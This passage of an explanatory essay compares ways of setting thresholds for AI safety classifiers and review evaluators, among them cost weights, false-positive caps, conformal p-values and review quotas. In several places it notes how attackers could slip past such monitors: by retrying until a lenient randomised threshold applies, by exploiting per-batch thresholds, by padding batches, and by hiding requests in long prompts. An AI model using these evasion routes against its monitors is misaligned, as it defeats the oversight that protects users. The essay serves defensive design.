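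They added up the error rates on several datasets, each multiplied by a weight. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless questions about security that resemble attacks. They wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but thought it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally.

For choosing the threshold, only ordinary prompts and short attacks had validation data, so the procedure came down to minimising

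$$50 \times \text{false positive rate} + 5 \times \text{miss rate}$$

Unlike F1, this measure is a sum over messages, because each mistake adds a fixed amount that depends only on which dataset the message came from. If Kramár and colleagues doubled the number of attacks in the validation data, the best threshold would also stay the same, apart from random variation.

The weights seem to treat false alarms as ten times worse than misses, but they apply to rates, and live traffic has far more harmless prompts than attacks. If p is the prevalence, these weights minimise the total cost of errors on live traffic when

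$$\frac{\text{cost of one miss}}{\text{cost of one false alarm}} = \frac{5}{50} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, the right side is about 1,000, so the weights imply that missing one attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. For a classifier whose best F1 is 0.5, maximising F1 means counting a miss as only three times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues didn't get the weights right the first time. They began with a weight of 1 on misses, found that the probes missed far too many attacks, and raised it to 5. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change had these effects on test data:

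| Weight on misses | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |

The weights also determined which of 100 training runs was kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. In a million prompts containing 100 short attacks, the second row means about 4,900 more false alarms and 8 more attacks caught, or roughly 600 false alarms per additional attack caught. At this prevalence, catching one more attack justifies up to 200 false alarms with a weight of 1 and up to 1,000 with a weight of 5, so the trade is worth making with a weight of 5 but not with a weight of 1.

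They could have asked directly whether catching one more attack justifies 600 false alarms. The answer depends on what happens after a flag. A rate of 0.7% would be high for automatic refusals, at 14 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses.

Kramár and colleagues also tried fixed limits on the false positive rate but found the resulting scores confusing, because they jumped at the limit. With a limit of 0.1%, a probe at 0.099% would pass and a nearly identical one at 0.101% would fail. The jumps are a nuisance when comparing dozens of designs but matter less to a developer who only needs to choose a threshold for one classifier.

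Their two-stage design sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and has a language model decide the rest. The probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, unlike the first stage in Anthropic's system. In the best version, the language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the weighted error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty margins were wide.

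A developer could match a computing budget more exactly by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this because an attacker could resend a request until the more lenient pair applied. Per-batch thresholds have a similar weakness. If a message that scores 0.3 is flagged in one hour, its sender can try again in the next, when the threshold may be higher.

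### Making the review queue worth reading

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 automatic evaluators that check the replies of MagicSchool's AI tools for problems, from mishandling a student in crisis to shallow reasoning. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether a product needs fixing. The evaluators never block anything, because a separate system handles urgent moderation.

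Each evaluator is a general-purpose language model with a written rubric, and it returns a pass or a fail instead of a score. Over six months, the evaluators returned a fail for 140,000 of 2.5 million cases. The team had a second model check those failures, and its results contradicted 94% of them. Analysts were spending their time on flags that mostly turned up no real problem.

With no score, there was no numerical threshold to raise. The team instead made failing harder in several ways. One was to run the same evaluator up to five times and flag a case only if every run failed it. If the runs vary independently, this works like a higher threshold on the chance that a single run fails the case:

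| Chance that one run fails the case | Flagged if three runs must agree | Flagged if five runs must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The system stops at the first pass, so most cases need only one run. Cases with split verdicts go to a separate list with lower priority. However, repetition removes only false alarms caused by random variation. If a badly written rubric makes the model fail a good reply every time, all five runs will produce the same false alarm.

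The team therefore rewrote rubrics as well. Under the old sycophancy rubric, the model had to fail any reply with three or more phrases of strong praise, so it failed replies that also gave a student specific corrections. Under the new one, the number of phrases is not enough to fail a reply, and the sycophancy must be unambiguous and dominate the reply. The team also chose the best language model for each evaluator.

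Rohlfs and colleagues measured the result on 2,482 synthetic cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Flags read per correct one | 167 | 2 |

The number of correct flags in this table rose by 19. Raising a threshold on fixed scores could not have caused that, because a stricter threshold cannot add any flags. The new models and rubrics must have correctly flagged problems that the old ones missed, unless the difference comes from how the team checked the flags. The team used fixed rules and human judgement for the 4,002 old flags but reviewed all 88 new ones by hand.

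Precision was a practical target because, unlike F1, it can be measured by labeling only the flagged cases. To check for missed problems, the team tested the evaluators on 570 synthetic severe cases, each written to contain an obvious failure. The new evaluators caught all of them, while the earlier versions caught 73% to 100%, depending on the evaluator.

Some evaluators had very few severe cases, so catching all of them is weaker evidence than it seems. The smallest set had 12 cases, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate at 73.5%. An evaluator with a true catch rate of 73.5% would still catch all 12 about once in 40 tries. For the largest set, with 79 cases, the lower end is 95.4%. These figures apply only to blatant failures, and a stricter rubric is most likely to miss the moderate ones.

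Most of the improvement had little to do with safety. Two evaluators, one for shallow answers and one for phrases typical of AI writing, produced about 61% of the original flags. The student safety evaluator went from about 35 flags to 6. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so precision on new cases could be lower. The results don't include five other evaluators, which checked whether replies followed instructions and still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases after similar changes.

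Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring a unanimous vote to flag a reply would be wrong for front-line moderation. If a single run catches a dangerous reply 95% of the time, a five-run panel that must be unanimous lets it through 23% of the time. That miss rate may be tolerable when the aim is to find recurring faults in a product, since the same fault will probably turn up again, but it is too high for deciding whether to send instructions for a weapon.

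### When the model or the traffic changes

A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes it. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the language model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the share of cases flagged rose from 3% to 89% in a single day. The team had to investigate before it could be sure that its products hadn't started making things up.

Different traffic can have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. It based its score on the most suspicious tokens in the prompt, and a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless token to score high.

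Both failures would be obvious in a chart of the daily flag rate, even without labels. The opposite failure, missing attacks, is much harder to spot. Another probe in the same tests averaged its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request inside a long prompt barely affected the result. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Its flag rate on ordinary prompts also fell, from 1.05% on short prompts to 0.5% on long ones, which a developer watching only the flag rate might have mistaken for an improvement.

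## What can be used instead of F1 to set the threshold?

Google DeepMind's weights on errors and Anthropic's cap on flags resemble rules that long predate chatbots. A developer can assign a weight to each kind of error, cap the false positive rate, cap the share of flags that are wrong, or review a fixed number of messages. These rules differ in what the developer has to know beforehand, what they guarantee, and whether other people's messages can affect the decision on a given message.

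### Pricing the two errors

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let c_FN be the cost of missing a harmful message and c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless one. For a message with a calibrated score s, passing it costs s × c_FN on average and flagging it costs (1 − s) × c_FP. Flagging is at least as cheap when

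$$s \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2, and the message at 0.3 gets a flag in both Batch A and Batch B. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to express them in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as possible harms.

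A threshold of 0.001 may look absurd, because 999 out of 1,000 messages that score right at it are harmless. But Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The two thresholds from the earlier example of a million live messages, 100 of them harmful, show how far this can diverge from F1:

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | F1 | Total cost if a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms |
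|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 9,999 | 0.018 | 19,999 |
| Higher | 60 | 10 | 0.706 | 40,010 |

The lower threshold has a far worse F1 but half the total loss from misses and false alarms. It catches 30 more harmful messages and raises 9,989 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 333 times as bad as a false alarm.

Costs can also vary from one item to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 payment at 15% and a $1,000 payment at 4%. A moderation system could likewise have a very low threshold for weapons and a high one for rude jokes because of the difference in how severe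 the harm is. Thresholds chosen to maximize macro F1 differ between categories because of how well the classifier performs in each one.

The cost rule also gives more sensible results than F1 when a classifier can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. If every message gets the same calibrated score, that score is the share of messages that are harmful. With a threshold of 0.001, the classifier flags nothing when that share is below 1 in 1,000 and everything when it is above. Maximising F1 means flagging everything in both cases.

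Whether to flag a message with a given probability of harm never depends on other messages. But that probability can change with the prevalence of harm in the traffic, because a message with the same wording is more likely to be harmful during a wave of attacks. Elkan proved a version of the prevalence correction used earlier for test sets. Suppose the developer calibrated the scores on a balanced test set and wants to flag at a live probability of 0.001. At a live prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the threshold on the raw score is 0.91. If an attack raises the prevalence to 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.50, so the developer flags more messages.

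### Are the costs too hard to state?

The usual objection is that nobody knows how bad each kind of error is. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes this point about medical screening, where some consequences of a wrong result, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price precisely. It would be at least as hard to say how many refused chemistry questions are as bad as one answered request for help making a nerve agent.

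But F1 also weights misses against false alarms, and the weighting changes with the classifier's performance. A miss counts 1.2 times as much as a false alarm when the best F1 is 0.9, and 19 times as much when it is 0.1. Any threshold t on calibrated scores is right only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a developer who sets a threshold makes this judgement even if they don't state it.

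A rough range for how much worse a miss is than a false flag is often enough. If a miss is between 500 and 2,000 times as bad, the threshold lies between about 0.0005 and 0.002. The developer can look at a sample of messages that score in that range and ask whether users would mind having them refused. If few messages fall there, the exact ratio hardly matters.

Costs are also easy to state inconsistently. Elkan's example is a bank loan dataset whose published costs are 1 for rejecting a customer who would have repaid, 5 for lending to one who defaults, and 0 for either correct decision. A rejected customer brings in no money whether or not they would have repaid, so both kinds of rejection should have the same cost, but the dataset gives them costs of 1 and 0.

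The equivalent mistake in moderation is to treat correct flags as free, even though each one takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose a review costs 1 and a missed harmful message causes a loss of 2. Counting correct flags as free gives a threshold of 1/3. But every review costs 1 and prevents the loss of 2 only if the message is harmful, so the right threshold is 1/2. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) define costs this way from the start in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. With calibrated scores, their best threshold is the cost of acting on a flag divided by the loss from a miss.

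Calibration is the harder problem in practice, because the cost rule requires accurate probabilities near the threshold. A developer checking whether messages scored around 0.001 are harmful one time in a thousand would have to label about 10,000 of them to find ten harmful ones. If the scores rank messages well but are badly calibrated, Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically. He advises against the common alternative, changing the mix of training data. To make a threshold of 0.5 equivalent to one of 0.001, a developer would have to discard 999 of every 1,000 harmless examples. Elkan also argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the standard methods he examined.

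### Capping the false positive rate

A developer who can't say how much worse one kind of error is than the other may still know how many false alarms users will tolerate. Neyman–Pearson classification minimises one error rate while capping the other. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) treats it as a separate paradigm from cost-sensitive learning. Both approaches choose from the same possible thresholds on a given set of scores, but Neyman–Pearson classification doesn't require error weights or calibrated scores.

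The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on a sample of harmless examples within the cap, but this exceeds the cap on new data about half the time. The false positive rate on the sample is as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a cap of 5%, and the true false positive rate was within the cap in only about half of them.

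Their solution is to aim below the cap by a calculated margin. The developer scores n harmless examples that played no part in training and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, and the classifier flags anything above it. With a cap of α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, k is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\,\alpha^{\,n-j} \le \delta$$

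The threshold is too low if it falls below the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. This happens only if at least k of the n examples also fall below that score, and the sum is the probability that they do.

For a cap of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the method allows the following:

| Harmless examples | Examples that may score above the threshold | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
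| Fewer than 2,995 | No threshold qualifies | – |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

The minimum of 2,995 examples comes from Tong and colleagues' formula log δ / log(1 − α). If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 2,995 examples would be 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or just under 5%. A larger sample shrinks the safety margin, which allows a lower threshold and therefore better recall.

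Harmless examples are plentiful, but the developer has to be sure that they are harmless. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 2,995 live messages has a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful message. With a sample this small, the threshold is the highest score in it, so if the highest-scoring message is harmful, the classifier will pass every message with the same score or lower, including most of the harmful ones. Someone should therefore read the top-scoring examples before setting the threshold.

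Once the threshold is set, other people's messages have no effect on a decision. The guarantee also holds at any prevalence, because it concerns only harmless messages. It does not cover recall, so if the classifier ranks messages badly, the developer can meet the cap and still miss nearly all the harm.

Tong and colleagues' method can also cap the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses. They applied it to data on state-led mass killings, where failing to predict one is worse than a false warning. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. Their results suggested that one model could keep the share of missed mass killings below 20%, with 90% confidence, if its users accepted false warnings in up to 40% of the other cases.

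A cap on misses suits the first stage of a two-stage system, where a false alarm only uses some extra computation. To cap misses at 5% with 95% confidence, it is enough to collect 59 harmful examples and set the threshold so that the first stage flags all of them. But those examples have to be a random sample of the harm the classifier will face, and future attacks will probably differ from past ones. Tong and colleagues list this requirement of similar, independent examples as a limitation of their method.

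### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied a related method to detecting phishing and spam. They scored 2,000 legitimate emails and used them to convert each new email's score into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high}}{2{,}001}$$

If 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as a new email, the new email's p-value is 20/2,001, or just under 0.01. A legitimate email has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the email is legitimate, because that probability also depends on how common phishing is.

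The p-value determines what happens to the email:

| p-value | Action | Legitimate emails that get this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Delivered without review | – |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | An analyst reviews it | At most 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | A specialist reviews it | At most 1% |
| 0.005 or less | Blocked automatically, but reversibly | At most 0.5% |

Bista and colleagues compared ConformalGuard with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data. They tested three classifiers on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%.

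| Classifier | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, ConformalGuard | Recall, ordinary | Recall, ConformalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

ConformalGuard met the target every time, but it greatly reduced recall for GPT-4o. For Claude, it lowered F1 from 0.949 to 0.930, so a team choosing by F1 would have kept the threshold with four times the permitted false positive rate.

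The two prompted models did worse partly because their scores were coarse. BERT produced 1,176 different scores, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10. For GPT-4o, the next lower threshold would have flagged a group of emails with the same score and exceeded the 1% target for false positives, so ConformalGuard had to use a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Temperature scaling didn't help, because it can't separate emails with identical scores.

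The ordinary method's 4.0% false positive rate is suspiciously high. A threshold that flags 4% of legitimate emails should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, but the target allowed only 17. Chance can't explain that gap if the validation and test emails were alike. The ordinary threshold probably landed on one of the shared scores and flagged every email that had it. A developer could have caught this by counting the false alarms on the validation set, so the comparison may overstate what the conformal method adds.

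Finer scores helped more. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers and averaged the scores from three runs, which raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105. Recall under ConformalGuard rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. They also tried keeping the original scores and breaking ties at random. Recall reached 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions depended on a random draw, so the same email could be flagged on one attempt and passed on the next.

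When 2% of emails were phishing, ConformalGuard with BERT cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). The choice of threshold therefore matters to reviewers even when a classifier is very good.

ConformalGuard's guarantee is weaker than Tong and colleagues' because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 2,000 legitimate emails and finely graded scores, ConformalGuard lets 19 score above the 1% threshold, while Tong and colleagues' rule lets 12 at 95% confidence. About 47% of calibration sets would give ConformalGuard an actual false positive rate above 1%, though usually only slightly. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a company with an unlucky calibration set may get invalid results repeatedly. They developed stricter p-values that hold for a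 chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

### What happens when traffic shifts

Both kinds of cap assume that future harmless messages resemble the calibration examples. Bista and colleagues state that if the old and new mixes of harmless messages differ by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the false positive rate is at most α + ε.

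The strict caps that developers need for blocking are the easiest to break when traffic changes. Suppose 2% of harmless traffic is now of a new kind, perhaps because a chemistry app has started using the model. A cap of 1% weakens to 3%, which may be tolerable, but a cap of 0.1% weakens to 2.1%, which is 21 times the target.

When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from another collection, SpamAssassin, its false positive rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%. The change of source accounts for only part of that rate, since BERT's rate on SpamAssassin was 1.1% even when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions. A new jailbreak wouldn't break ConformalGuard's guarantee on the false positive rate, because it changes only the harmful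 messages. It would lower recall, which ConformalGuard doesn't guarantee.

A developer can watch for shifts by comparing recent scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that raises an alarm when the two sets of scores are distributed too differently. With a window of 100 messages, the monitor detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 messages on average. But most of the shifted messages were harmful and the reference messages were harmless, which made the change unusually easy to detect. On mixed production traffic, the monitor's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

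Repairing the threshold after an alarm is harder. One method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of Leong's four classifiers, the model that estimated this resemblance separated old and new messages perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight. The correction had no effect, and the failure wasn't visible in the output. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions improved the results for shifts over time, but Leong didn't check whether it helped with other shifts. Collecting fresh harmless examples and setting the threshold again seems safer.

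### Capping the share of false flags

When harm is rare, most of the flags reviewers see can be false even if the false positive rate is low. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a search for drugs among molecules of which only 3% are active. A conformal method that was correct for 90% of all molecules produced a shortlist in which about 80% were inactive. The method's errors made up 10% of all molecules and the active ones only 3%, so at least 10 out of every 13 selections had to be wrong. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive.

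If reviewers' time is the main concern, a developer can cap the expected share of flags that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m messages in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m}$$

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the cap. It then flags the k messages with the smallest p-values.

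With 100 messages and a cap of 10%, a message with a p-value of 0.01 gets a flag if at least ten messages, including itself, have p-values of 0.01 or lower. In a batch of 100 harmless messages, about one would have such a low p-value by chance. If ten messages do, roughly one of them is a false alarm, which is what the cap allows.

So the decision on one message still depends on the others, but in the opposite direction to F1. Suppose message X has a p-value of 0.01, eight others have p-values of 0.001, and the remaining 91 are all above 0.1. The procedure flags the eight but not X, because the ninth-smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.009. If another message with a p-value of 0.001 replaces one of the 91, X has the tenth-smallest p-value and is flagged. Under F1, adding a strong case raises the threshold and makes X less likely to be flagged.

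Unlike with F1, blatantly harmful requests don't help a borderline one pass, but someone could send them to get other people's borderline requests flagged. An attacker could also hide a borderline request by adding many harmless ones to the batch. Adding 100 messages with p-values above 0.1 to X's batch of 100 would lower the cut-off for the tenth-smallest p-value from 0.01 to 0.005, and X would pass again. As with F1, these effects become small when the batch is large and the traffic is stable.

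The cap applies to the flags as a group. If nine flags are certainly right, the tenth can be certainly wrong and the share of false flags is still 10%. If flags lead to refusals, the cap doesn't protect the tenth user from being wrongly refused. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) recommends the procedure for exploratory screening, such as drug discovery, where the aim is to use follow-up resources well. For risk-sensitive decisions such as diagnosis, it points to a fixed cut-off that limits the chance of even one false selection.

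Unlike F1, the procedure's cap on false flags has a clear meaning for batches that contain nothing harmful. Jin and Candès count the share of false flags as zero when there are no flags. In a batch with nothing harmful, any flag makes the share 100%, so a cap of 10% means that, on average, at most one such batch in ten gets any flags.

When harm is rare, the procedure may flag nothing, because a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless calibration examples. With 2,000 examples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. In a batch of a million messages with a 10% cap, about 5,000 messages would need that value for the procedure to flag any. If 100 messages were harmful and all had the smallest value, about 500 harmless ones would also have it by chance, and the total of 600 would be too few. To flag just the 100 harmful ones, the developer would need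 at least 99,999 harmless calibration examples.

All the conformal p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration examples, and this shared dependence can invalidate some statistical tests. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, but again only on average over calibration sets.

### Reviewing a fixed number

A team can choose to read the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day. It then doesn't need labels, calibrated scores or estimates of how bad each kind of error is to set the threshold, but this rule only guarantees how many conversations the team will read.

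A quota excludes borderline cases on days with a lot of abuse, as F1 does. If a team reads the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day, it will read one that scores 0.3 on a quiet day when the hundredth-highest score is 0.05. But if a wave of abuse brings in 150 conversations that score above 0.8, the team won't read the one at 0.3, and it will also miss 50 of the 150. If the scores are calibrated, more than 40 of those 50 would probably be harmful. On a day with almost no harm, the team spends its time on harmless conversations.

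The score of the last conversation read shows whether the quota is the right size. Suppose missing a harmful conversation is 100 times as bad as spending the time on a review. A review is then worth doing if the conversation has at least a 0.01 probability of being harmful. If the team reaches its quota at a score of 0.8, it needs more reviewers that day. If the quota would take it down to 0.001, it can stop early, at 0.01. A developer can combine the quota with this threshold by having the team read the highest-scoring conversations first and stop when it runs out of time or the scores fall below 0.01.

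Ranking by score alone also ignores severity. A 2% chance of serious help with a weapon may deserve a reviewer's attention before a 90% chance of a rude joke. Multiplying each probability by a rough severity would put the weapons case first, but it again requires stating how harmful each outcome is.

### Comparing models

A developer choosing between classifiers should compare them under the rule that will set the threshold in deployment. If the errors have known costs, the best classifier is the one with the lowest total cost at its cost-based threshold. If the team will read 100 conversations, the best classifier is the one whose 100 highest-scoring conversations include the largest number of harmful ones. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of flags is fixed, precision and recall rank models in the same order, because only the number of correct flags can vary.

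When the cost ratio is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the cost over a plausible range of ratios. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label (1 or 0), does this with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1. Only 0.15% of that weight falls on thresholds between 0.0005 and 0.002, the range for a miss that is 500 to 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues therefore derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that cover only the range a developer cares about. Most researchers use much simpler metrics. In a survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, although it treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

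If a developer will cap false positives, it makes sense to compare detectors by their recall at that cap. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors by their recall at a false positive rate of 5%. It also reports the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which summarises the ranking at all thresholds. The detector that did better on one measure didn't always do better on the other. A rate of 5% is common in research, but it would mean about 50,000 false alarms in a million messages, so a developer who plans to block at 0.1% should compare recall at 0.1%.

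Chen and colleagues build their detectors from safe prompts alone, and setting a Neyman–Pearson threshold also takes only harmless examples. A developer could therefore build a classifier and cap its false positive rate without any harmful examples, but would need some to test whether it catches harmful prompts.

In the table, "escalation" means sending a message to a second automatic check, and "review" means offline reading by people.

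| Rule | What the developer needs | What it controls | Effect of adding a strong case to the batch | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs | Calibrated scores and a cost ratio | Expected cost | None at a given probability of harm | Blocking, escalation, review, comparing models by total cost |
| Cap on the false positive rate | Harmless examples | Share of harmless messages flagged | None | Blocking, comparing models by recall at the cap |
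| Cap on the miss rate | Representative harmful examples | Share of harmful messages missed | None | Escalation |
| Cap on the share of false flags | Many harmless examples and a complete batch | Expected share of flags that are wrong | Other flags become more likely | Review |
| Review quota | A good ranking and a complete batch | Workload | Other flags become less likely | Review, comparing models by harm found in the top k |
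| F1 | Labelled data or calibrated scores | Neither error rate separately | Other flags become less likely if the threshold is recomputed | Rough comparison of models on the same test set |
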